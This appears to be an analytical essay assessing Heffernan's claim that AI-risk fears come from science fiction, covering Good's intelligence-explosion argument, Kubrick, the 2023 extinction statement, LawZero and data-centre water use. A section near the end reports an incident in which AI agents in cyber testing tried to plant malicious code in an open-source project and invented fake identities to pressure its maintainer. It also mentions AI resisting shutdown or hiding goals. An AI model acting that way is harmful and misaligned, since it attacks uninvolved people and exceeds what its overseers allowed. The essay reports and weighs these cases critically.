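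Heffernan's quotation from Good starts just after his argument. Good had defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses the cleverest human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could design better ones still, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. No step in this argument comes from a novel, and Good mentions science fiction to complain that hardly anyone else was discussing the point. Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, traces the idea to something Good wrote in 1959, six years before the famous paper. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician who also wrote science fiction, quotes the argument from the same passage in *Technological Singularity* but leaves out the remark about fiction.

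Good's reasoning works only if the improvements don't shrink too quickly, so it isn't the "simple and elegant proof" that a writer in Gizmodo called it. If each generation of machines designs a successor that is 50 per cent better, then after ten generations the machines are about 58 times as good as the first. But if the gain halves each time, from 50 per cent to 25, then 12.5, and so on, the machines never become more than about 2.4 times as good as the first, however many generations follow.

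Good also thought an ultraintelligent machine would probably arrive in the twentieth century, and it didn't. He wrote as if thinking were the only limit on design, but new machines also need experiments, factories and electricity. Heffernan's interest in the physical side of computing would have given her a better criticism of Good than his remark about science fiction did.

### The transhumanists and their donors

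The Extropians, a group of transhumanists with secret handshakes and new names, had only about 300 members in their institute in 1994. In Heffernan's history, the philosopher Nick Bostrom did the most to make such ideas respectable. He founded the World Transhumanist Association in 1998 and the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005, with money from the futurist James Martin and later support from Elon Musk and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Similar institutes followed. Heffernan places one of them, the Future of Life Institute, at MIT, but it is an independent nonprofit that an MIT professor co-founded.

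Publicity helped too. The literary agent John Brockman promoted a "third culture" of scientists and technologists who took their ideas to the public without peer review. A blogger who heard Heffernan speak in Heidelberg reports in *artificial intelligence and the (post-)apocalyptic imaginary* that she also criticised *MIT Technology Review* for credulous coverage of AI in the early 2010s.

This plausibly explains why so many people have heard of the idea, but it doesn't show that the idea is wrong, since rich people also pay for sound research. Heffernan's contrast with climate science is stronger. Climate scientists spent the same decades collecting measurements and faced delay and denial, while investors passed over heat pumps, electric trains and tree planting to put billions into AI. Someone who believed the warnings about AI could still agree that this was a bad use of money.

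Two shorter works apply the argument to particular industries. Saint Mary's University lists "Fiction Writes Back: 'Limitless Profit,' Artificial Intelligence, and the Immortality Industry", from a 2020 issue of *Researcher: European Journal of Humanities & Social Sciences*, and the chapter on autonomous weapons, published by Bristol University Press. The immortality industry is easy to criticize because its customers pay now for something that nobody has yet delivered. Weapons are a harder case for an argument based on the difference between mecha and orga, because a drone that chooses its own targets is dangerous whether or not it is alive.

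### Kubrick's two films

Heffernan's main example of fiction and research influencing each other is the film director Stanley Kubrick. For *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968) he consulted Good and Marvin Minsky, who co-founded MIT's AI laboratory. He came away convinced, as he told an interviewer, that machines as intelligent as people, and with the same capacity for emotion, would soon share the world with us. HAL 9000, the ship's computer that murders most of the crew, was meant to make audiences think about that. The studio promised that everything in the film could happen within three decades. Boeing, General Electric and others gave props or advice in exchange for a place on screen, though IBM withdrew its support when it heard about HAL. Fifty years later, researchers were still asking whether they could build a computer to match HAL.

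By the 1980s AI had disappointed its backers, Minsky was predicting the field's collapse, and scientists agreed about the greenhouse effect. Kubrick was developing *A.I.* from a story by Brian Aldiss. He again invited AI researchers to advise him, among them Hans Moravec, who had written about moving human minds into robots. But he called this film a fairy tale and wanted to name it *Pinocchio*. When Arthur C. Clarke, his co-writer on *2001*, sent him a treatment, Kubrick hated it and asked Clarke to tear it up. Spielberg made the film after Kubrick's death in 1999. Heffernan's reading of it builds on a 2018 article in *English Studies in Africa*.

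The film begins after rising seas have drowned New York, Amsterdam and Venice. Professor Hobby, who runs a robot company and has lost a son, proposes building a robot child that will always love its owner. The prototype, David, goes to a couple whose own son is in suspended animation. When the son recovers, the mother abandons David in the woods. She has read him *Pinocchio*, and he insists, over her protests, that stories are real. He sets out to find the Blue Fairy and become a real boy, but finds a factory full of identical Davids ready for shipping. He ends up under the sea, praying to a fairground statue for two thousand years. Heffernan compares the AI industry to David, who can't tell a story from a fact, while Hobby makes money from his confusion.

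This works well for Hobby, who boasts to his staff in a flooded city about how far they have come. It is less convincing as evidence that Kubrick had stopped believing in intelligent machines, a possibility Heffernan raises only as a question. Aldiss, whom Heffernan quotes on Kubrick's obsession with the Blue Fairy, also recalled that Kubrick always wanted "the eventual triumph of the robots". The film ends that way, with humanity extinct and highly advanced machines surviving.

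Heffernan is also sure that David feels nothing, and points to the scene in which technicians clean spinach out of his circuits and he tells his mother that it doesn't hurt. But David later destroys another David in a jealous rage, and Spielberg leaves some doubt about whether he feels anything. A critic who values fiction for its openness should probably leave that question open. A film also can't show whether mecha will ever become orga.

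### The 2023 statement and the displacement of guilt

In May 2023 the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, along with the heads of the leading AI companies, signed a statement about the danger of human extinction. Heffernan describes it as a warning that a superintelligent AI "might evolve, outsmart humans, and turn against us". The statement, published in the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), is a single sentence. The signatories declare that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. They don't mention superintelligence or AI turning against humans.

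The organisers kept the statement short on purpose. DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) quotes them as wanting to "open up discussion" of risks that people found hard to raise. A short text also let people with different fears sign it. Bova's *Read This Terrifying One-Sentence Statement About AI's Threat to Humanity* reports that Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, gave reporters a list of dangers that included people using AI to make biological weapons. Someone with that fear is worried about terrorists using a chatbot, not about a machine like HAL.

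Heffernan's description, including the rogue machines, fits the center better than it fits the sentence. On its website, the center discusses AI systems that might seek power or resist shutdown, and Hendrycks told a Canadian broadcaster that an AI could conceal its goals. Critics say that such warnings distract from present harms. In its press release, the center says it is crucial to address those harms too, but the signatories signed only the sentence, which does not mention present harms.

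Heffernan allows that some people who issue these warnings are cynics. She says the "true believers" suffer from displacement, the psychoanalytic term for moving a feeling from something a person can't face to something easier to face. Freud's famous example was Little Hans, a boy whose fear of horses Freud explained as fear of his father. In Heffernan's account, people in AI fear autonomous machines because they can't admit what their industry is doing to society and the planet.

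Some of the evidence counts against this explanation. Turing described the danger in 1951, when there were only a few computers in the world and no AI industry to feel guilty about. The signatories include professors who work on climate change and should have little need of a substitute for environmental damage as a worry. Meta was the large company whose leaders had not signed, though its data centres use power and water like everyone else's.

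Heffernan could answer that the guilt is about the older and wider habit of treating nature as dead matter to exploit, which the paper traces to the Enlightenment. But guilt that broad could explain almost any fear in any modern person. Because the guilt is unconscious, a believer's denial wouldn't be evidence against it. The theory also doesn't account for someone who has heard the arguments and found them convincing.

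Hinton is Heffernan's chief example. He told CNN that there are very few cases of a less intelligent thing controlling a more intelligent one. People who share his worry often mention mountain gorillas, which humans have endangered. Heffernan objects that Hinton treats violence and manipulation as signs of intelligence and projects them onto machines. But people who bring up the gorillas openly acknowledge the harm humans do to other species and reason from it. The comparison also doesn't assume that machines would be violent, since many gorillas lost their forest to farmers who had nothing against them.

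People can blame companies and also fear what they build. Heffernan's own model of good reading is Čapek's play *R.U.R.*, in which corporate greed causes a machine takeover. The play is about a factory that makes artificial workers. Its director promises an end to poverty, much as Sam Altman of OpenAI promises "increasing abundance". Meanwhile, the owners get rich and governments use the robots as soldiers. The robots then wipe out nearly everyone.

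### What an idea's origin can show

Heffernan is right that fiction has shaped the field, especially robotics. DeFalco notes in *Reading Robots* that designers often name Isaac Asimov's novels and Pixar films as inspiration for how their robots look and behave. But an idea can come from a story and still be true. In 1932 the physicist Leo Szilard read *The World Set Free*, H. G. Wells's novel about a war fought with atomic bombs. The next year he thought of the nuclear chain reaction, which would make such bombs possible. The novel was not evidence for or against his idea, which physicists confirmed by experimenting with uranium.

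An idea's origin matters when a person has no other reason to believe it. If someone fears a robot uprising only because of *The Terminator*, pointing out that it is a film is a good reply. Heffernan treats Turing and Good as if they too relied only on fiction, but both gave reasons for their views.

Heffernan criticises the researchers Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal for a similar mistake. In 2019 they sorted the hopes and fears in 300 fictional and non-fictional works about AI into four broad categories, to encourage a more balanced discussion of the technology. Heffernan objects that these categories lose the history and culture behind each work, and that Cave and Dihal ignore the difference between fiction and non-fiction. The loss of detail matters less for their purpose, because they were studying how people respond to AI, and a novel can frighten someone as much as a forecast can. Her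 second objection is stronger, because anyone who wants to know whether a fear is reasonable has to separate the stories from the arguments. Good's paper belongs with the arguments, even though it mentions science fiction.

Heffernan's best reply would be to drop the claim that the idea is based on fiction and ask what fiction adds to it. Good explained how machines might become much better than people at design, but not why they would want anything. He only hoped that they would be "docile", a word used for servants and horses. People who have read a lot of novels may not notice this omission, because they expect an intelligent character to have desires and to resent a master. Heffernan comes close to this point when she objects that Turing imagined the machines as an immortal "they".

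People who worry about AI can answer that their concern doesn't depend on machines feeling resentment. A system with almost any goal is more likely to reach it if it stays switched on and gathers resources, so it might resist being shut down. Heffernan quotes the center's warning about "flawed objectives", which is a worry of this kind. Researchers have to test real systems to find out whether they behave this way, and the results will be much stronger evidence than anything in *Erewhon*.

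## Public statements on AI risk and the replies to them

Heffernan took the argument to a wider audience soon after the extinction statement of May 2023. That December, in CBC's *From C-3PO to The Terminator* (2023), she talked to the radio host Jeff Douglas for about 20 minutes about how science fiction has influenced some AI developers and why we should be wary of this. In the interview about the Toronto fellowship the following March, Johnston quotes her on how literal reading limits fiction. Novelists can imagine many futures, but in the industry's version the future "only has one direction and it is automated".

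In *Absence of Intelligence*, Johnston (2024) lists the topics of a podcast that Heffernan recorded with the historian Melissa Gismondi. They discussed hype, the environment, the concentration of wealth in the tech industry, and the need for regulation. Many people who fear rogue machines also want regulation. A law requiring companies to test their models and report accidents would suit both people who worry about superintelligence and people who consider it fiction and worry about monopolies.

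Heffernan gave the Wiegand Lecture in Toronto on 23 February 2026. According to the Jackman Humanities Institute's *Where Artificial Intelligence and Fiction Meet* (2026), her abstract pairs technologists with writers: Peter Thiel with J. R. R. Tolkien, Demis Hassabis with Douglas Adams, and Elon Musk with Gene Roddenberry, who created *Star Trek*. Thiel co-founded Palantir, which sells data-analysis software to armies and police forces and is named after the seeing-stones in *The Lord of the Rings*. Denethor, the ruler of Gondor, uses one of these stones to spy on his enemy. The stone shows him real things, but the enemy influences which ones, and he despairs and burns himself to death. Someone who took only the technology from Tolkien would miss this warning about relying on it.

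Heffernan also asks what we lose by turning language into numbers. A language model splits text into short pieces and represents each piece as a long list of numbers. During training, a program adjusts the model to improve its predictions of the next piece. Heffernan told Johnston that such machines "strip away context, culture, and history". This is partly true. The model recalculates its numbers for "bank" according to the surrounding words, so the numbers differ for a riverbank and a lender. But it has no reliable record of a passage's historical context, such as who wrote it, when, or for whom, unless the text mentions it.

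Saint Mary's University's *News and Events* gives the lecture a blunter title, "Literature Versus the AI Industry". The lecture was probably the basis of *Science fiction isn't fact, no matter what Big Tech tells you*, the 15 April 2026 episode of CBC's radio programme *Ideas*. The title and date fit, but the episode listing doesn't name the speaker, so the match is unconfirmed.

Few people have replied to Heffernan directly. The blog post *artificial intelligence and the (post-)apocalyptic imaginary*, written after the Heidelberg talk, called the talk "interesting and strident". It suggested that veterans of the AI debate might not find much new in it, but welcomed the insistence on keeping science fiction apart from science fact. Most of the useful replies come from people who were answering someone else, or from tests of AI systems.

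### LawZero

On Bluesky in 2026, Heffernan supported a boycott of generative AI. She also objected to people describing models as virtuous or misbehaving, and criticised the use of Canadian public money for LawZero, a Montreal nonprofit that Yoshua Bengio founded in 2025. The boycott does not cover tools such as programs that help radiologists read scans, so it is compatible with her earlier remark that machine learning has lots to offer.

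According to The Logic's *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI*, Bengio was impressed and then alarmed by how quickly ChatGPT had mastered language. He thought that more capable successors could be dangerous if the wrong people got hold of them or if they turned against their makers. These concerns, which have little to do with novels, led him to start LawZero to build guardrails for such systems. He plans a "Scientist AI" that has no goals of its own and estimates how likely an action is to cause harm. If another AI proposed something too risky, the guardrail would block it.

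LawZero's name does come from fiction. Isaac Asimov's "Zeroth Law" forbids a robot to harm humanity or, through inaction, to let humanity come to harm. In *Robots and Empire* (1985), the robot Giskard follows this law and lets a plot to make the Earth radioactive go ahead, because he thinks it will drive people to settle the galaxy. He can't be sure he is right, and the uncertainty destroys his brain. Read with some attention to irony, the novel is a warning against letting a machine decide what is good for humanity. LawZero seems to heed that warning in its design, since its AI is supposed to give estimates and not act on them by itself.

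Whether taxpayers should fund LawZero is a separate question. The Logic describes blue-chip backers and a large potential market for safe AI, so LawZero may not need a subsidy, and Canada could spend the money on harms that are already happening. But a critic of corporate power should want some AI researchers to work outside the big companies, and public money is one way to pay them. I think Heffernan's objection depends mostly on whether the danger is real.

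### Whether "rogue AI" is only fiction

In the abstract for StFX's *DHSI East Keynote Lecture*, Heffernan calls the fear of superintelligent machines an irrational anxiety with "no basis in science" and regards it as displaced guilt. That view became harder to maintain in the summer of 2026, when the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) had an accident.

The AI Security Institute (AISI) tests what advanced models can do, including whether criminals could use them for cyberattacks. In its *Incident Report* (2026), AISI explains that it runs these tests with open internet access and some safety filters off. On 28 July its security team noticed unusual data leaving its systems. AI agents working on a cybersecurity puzzle had begun to act against real people and organisations. Dunton (2026) reports in *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing* that agents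 tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project and created fake identities to press its maintainer to approve the code.

Unsanctioned actions against real targets were infrequent. Schneier's *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* quotes the institute's count, in which 10 of 122 attempts at the puzzle included such actions. There were 19 actions in total, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by an OpenAI model.

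In a post on AISI's *Blog* on 23 October, the institute examined why Mythos 5 had pursued an unsanctioned supply-chain attack. Such an attack plants harmful code in a component that other programs rely on. The maintainer was worth pressing because a single careless approval can pass that code on to everyone who uses those programs, and many open-source projects depend on one or two volunteers to decide what goes in.

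The agents were trying to solve a puzzle, and nothing suggests that they resented anyone or wanted to rule, so the incident doesn't resemble *The Terminator*. Heffernan can still call "rogue AI" fiction if the term means a machine with a grudge, but not if it means an AI system that takes harmful actions nobody asked for, because such systems exist. According to MLex's *OpenAI, Anthropic incident prompts UK evaluation overhaul as AI risk shifts* (2026), the institute said the incident pointed to "a shift in the risk landscape", because harm can now occur without anyone deliberately misusing a model.

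In reply, critics ask when AI is really going rogue and when companies are just sloppy about oversight. Mél Hogan put this question to the writer Eryk Salvaggio in August on *The Data Fix with Dr. Mél Hogan*, where Heffernan had been a guest in June. The question is fair, since AISI itself had switched off filters and connected the agents to the internet. The people who build and run these systems are responsible for the harm they cause, but those who could be harmed still need to know about the danger. Hogan seems to agree up to a point, and says we can disbelieve the companies' hype and "still be a bit worried".

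The incident also shows why Heffernan dislikes words like "misbehaving". A headline about a model that lied and cheated presents the model as the culprit and leaves out the company. Anthropic encourages such language when it says that it wants Claude to be good, wise and virtuous. Schneier, a security expert, prefers "genie behavior", after the genie in folklore who grants the exact words of a wish and ignores what the person meant. Heffernan should have no objection to this image, because Schneier uses it to explain a test result, not as evidence for one.

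Fiction may affect real machines in a way that Heffernan's argument doesn't allow for. Finn (2026), in *The Science Fictional Politics of Governing Artificial Intelligence*, points out that companies have trained their models on stories about AI, and thinks those stories shape what the models become. A model trained on many stories of robot revolt may act out a similar story when a situation looks like the start of one. Anthropic has tried the reverse and trained some models on stories in which AI assistants give sound advice in ethically unclear situations. A prediction in a novel is still not evidence, but novels can now be training data, so engineers have a practical reason to care about which stories they use and how those stories end.

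### Data, computing and intelligence

In 2022 Heffernan told Saint Mary's University that the growth of storage, data, speed and algorithms has little to do with human intelligence. The linguist Emily Bender makes a more detailed case in *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which argues that the term was marketing from the start. In her account, John McCarthy and his colleagues needed a label that would tie together unrelated problems for a funder and set them apart from Norbert Wiener's cybernetics. They avoided having to support their founding assumption by calling it a conjecture. She adds that scientists who now speak of thinking machines benefit from what audiences remember from science fiction.

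Bender also objects to how researchers measure progress. They have treated a very large dataset, or a test made up of many tasks, as a sign of general ability, though a program could do well on every task in such a test without being able to do anything else. She says the programs that fold proteins, play chess and translate "are all separate systems", and that calling them all "AI" makes them look like one flexible mind.

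This last claim fairly described much of the field's history, but it soon became outdated. In July 2025, language models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians, which was enough for a gold medal. They wrote their proofs in ordinary language, and the problems were new, so they couldn't have copied the answers from their training data. The agents that wrote code and put pressure on a stranger in the AISI incident a year later also ran on language models.

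So the ingredients on Heffernan's list were enough to produce a machine that can do difficult mathematics. She could say that this still isn't human intelligence, and the AISI incident partly supports her. Most people who can write that kind of code would know without being told that a practice puzzle is no reason to attack a stranger's project. But a mind unlike ours can still be very capable, and most questions about risk depend on capability.

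### How much water a data centre uses

Heffernan's figure of 3 to 5 million gallons of water a day for a typical data centre is far too high. It seems to come from a remark that Venkatesh Uddameri, then director of the Texas Tech water center, made to NBC News in 2021. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimated in 2024 that all US data centres together used about 17 billion gallons for cooling in 2023, or roughly 47 million gallons a day. At 3 to 5 million gallons each, nine to sixteen data centres would use that much, and the country has thousands.

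The figure is closer to the truth for the very largest sites, and Heffernan's argument would be no weaker if she wrote "the largest" instead of "typical". Google's data centre in Council Bluffs, Iowa, consumed about a billion gallons in 2024, or 2.7 million a day. Power stations also use water to generate the electricity that data centres need, and the Berkeley researchers put that at 211 billion gallons, about twelve times the amount for cooling. Their numbers predate most of the current building boom. National totals also don't show the effect on a dry town where a new data centre wants a large share of the water supply.

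### Lepore and Smith on what technologists read

The historian Jill Lepore, whom Heffernan quoted in 2024 in defence of the humanities, has since made a similar argument in *The Rise and Fall of the Artificial State* (2026), a book about corporate-owned machines replacing elected government. In Scientific American's *Silicon Valley reads a lot of science fiction*, Lepore borrows a point from the science-fiction writer Ted Chiang. Nick Bostrom had imagined a machine that pursues the manufacture of paper clips so single-mindedly that it kills everyone. Chiang said that the modern corporation already pursues one goal without pity or remorse. In Lepore's summary, he also saw no particular reason for real robots to act this way, except that the people who run such corporations are programming them.

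Chiang's comparison explains the fear better than unconscious guilt does, because we can check it against how companies behave. But it's less reassuring than it sounds, because companies train agents by rewarding them for finishing tasks, and an agent that harms a bystander to finish a puzzle is roughly what the comparison would lead us to expect.

Lepore and Heffernan disagree about what fiction can do. Lepore's favourite example is "The Machine Stops" (1909) by E. M. Forster, one of the novelists Heffernan discusses in her first book. People in the story live in cells where a machine provides everything, and they die when it breaks down. Lepore finds some of this old science fiction "terrifyingly prescient". She also says that the machine in these stories always reaches its natural limits and stops, and she sees signs of this in the campaigns against data centres. Heffernan would surely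 object if an engineer reasoned like that. Forster's plot can help us notice how dependent we have become, but it isn't evidence of whether voters will stop a data centre in Virginia.

Noah Smith, an economics writer, takes the opposite view in Noahpinion's *In defense of science fiction*, a reply to the novelist Charles Stross and the scholar Tyler Austin Harper. Stross had complained in Scientific American that rich men were trying to build the inventions they had read about as teenagers. Smith reviews Stross's examples, such as Mars colonies, orbital habitats and longer lives, and finds that most science fiction presents them as good things, so the billionaires may have understood their books correctly. He also suspects that they choose books that suit opinions they already hold.

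If he is right about that, teaching engineers to read better would change less than Heffernan hopes. Lepore's own evidence supports this, since she says the men in question read Robert Heinlein and Asimov and ignore Octavia Butler and Ursula Le Guin. Even on Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000, the podcast Bender hosts with the sociologist Alex Hanna, a speaker doubted that technologists are simply trying to make their favourite books real.

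Smith doesn't object to fiction as inspiration, and suggests that it may have helped the engineers who improved solar panels and batteries. Heffernan could accept this, because wanting to build something is different from believing that a story proves it will work. Smith also finds it odd that Harper attacks people who worry about AI catastrophes, since Harper shares many of their worries. Heffernan is in much the same position. She would answer that talk of catastrophe lets the companies escape blame, but the AISI incident suggests that it doesn't necessarily do so.

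### *Where AI Meets Fiction* and the paper on Neom

*Where AI Meets Fiction*, the book Heffernan was writing during the Toronto fellowship, seems to be unpublished, and no publisher or date is public. Saint Mary's University's *Faculty & Staff* page did not list it among her publications in May 2025. The Jackman Humanities Institute's biography for the 2026 lecture doesn't mention it, though the lecture has nearly the same title. Heffernan may have delayed the book, changed its title or turned part of it into the lecture.

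She has also mentioned a paper in progress on Neom, the enormous city project in the Saudi desert, whose planners hired designers from science-fiction films. Saudi Arabia announced Neom in October 2017 at a conference in Riyadh, where it also declared a humanoid robot named Sophia a citizen. Many people pointed out that Sophia appeared on stage without a headscarf or a male guardian, which Saudi women were not free to do.
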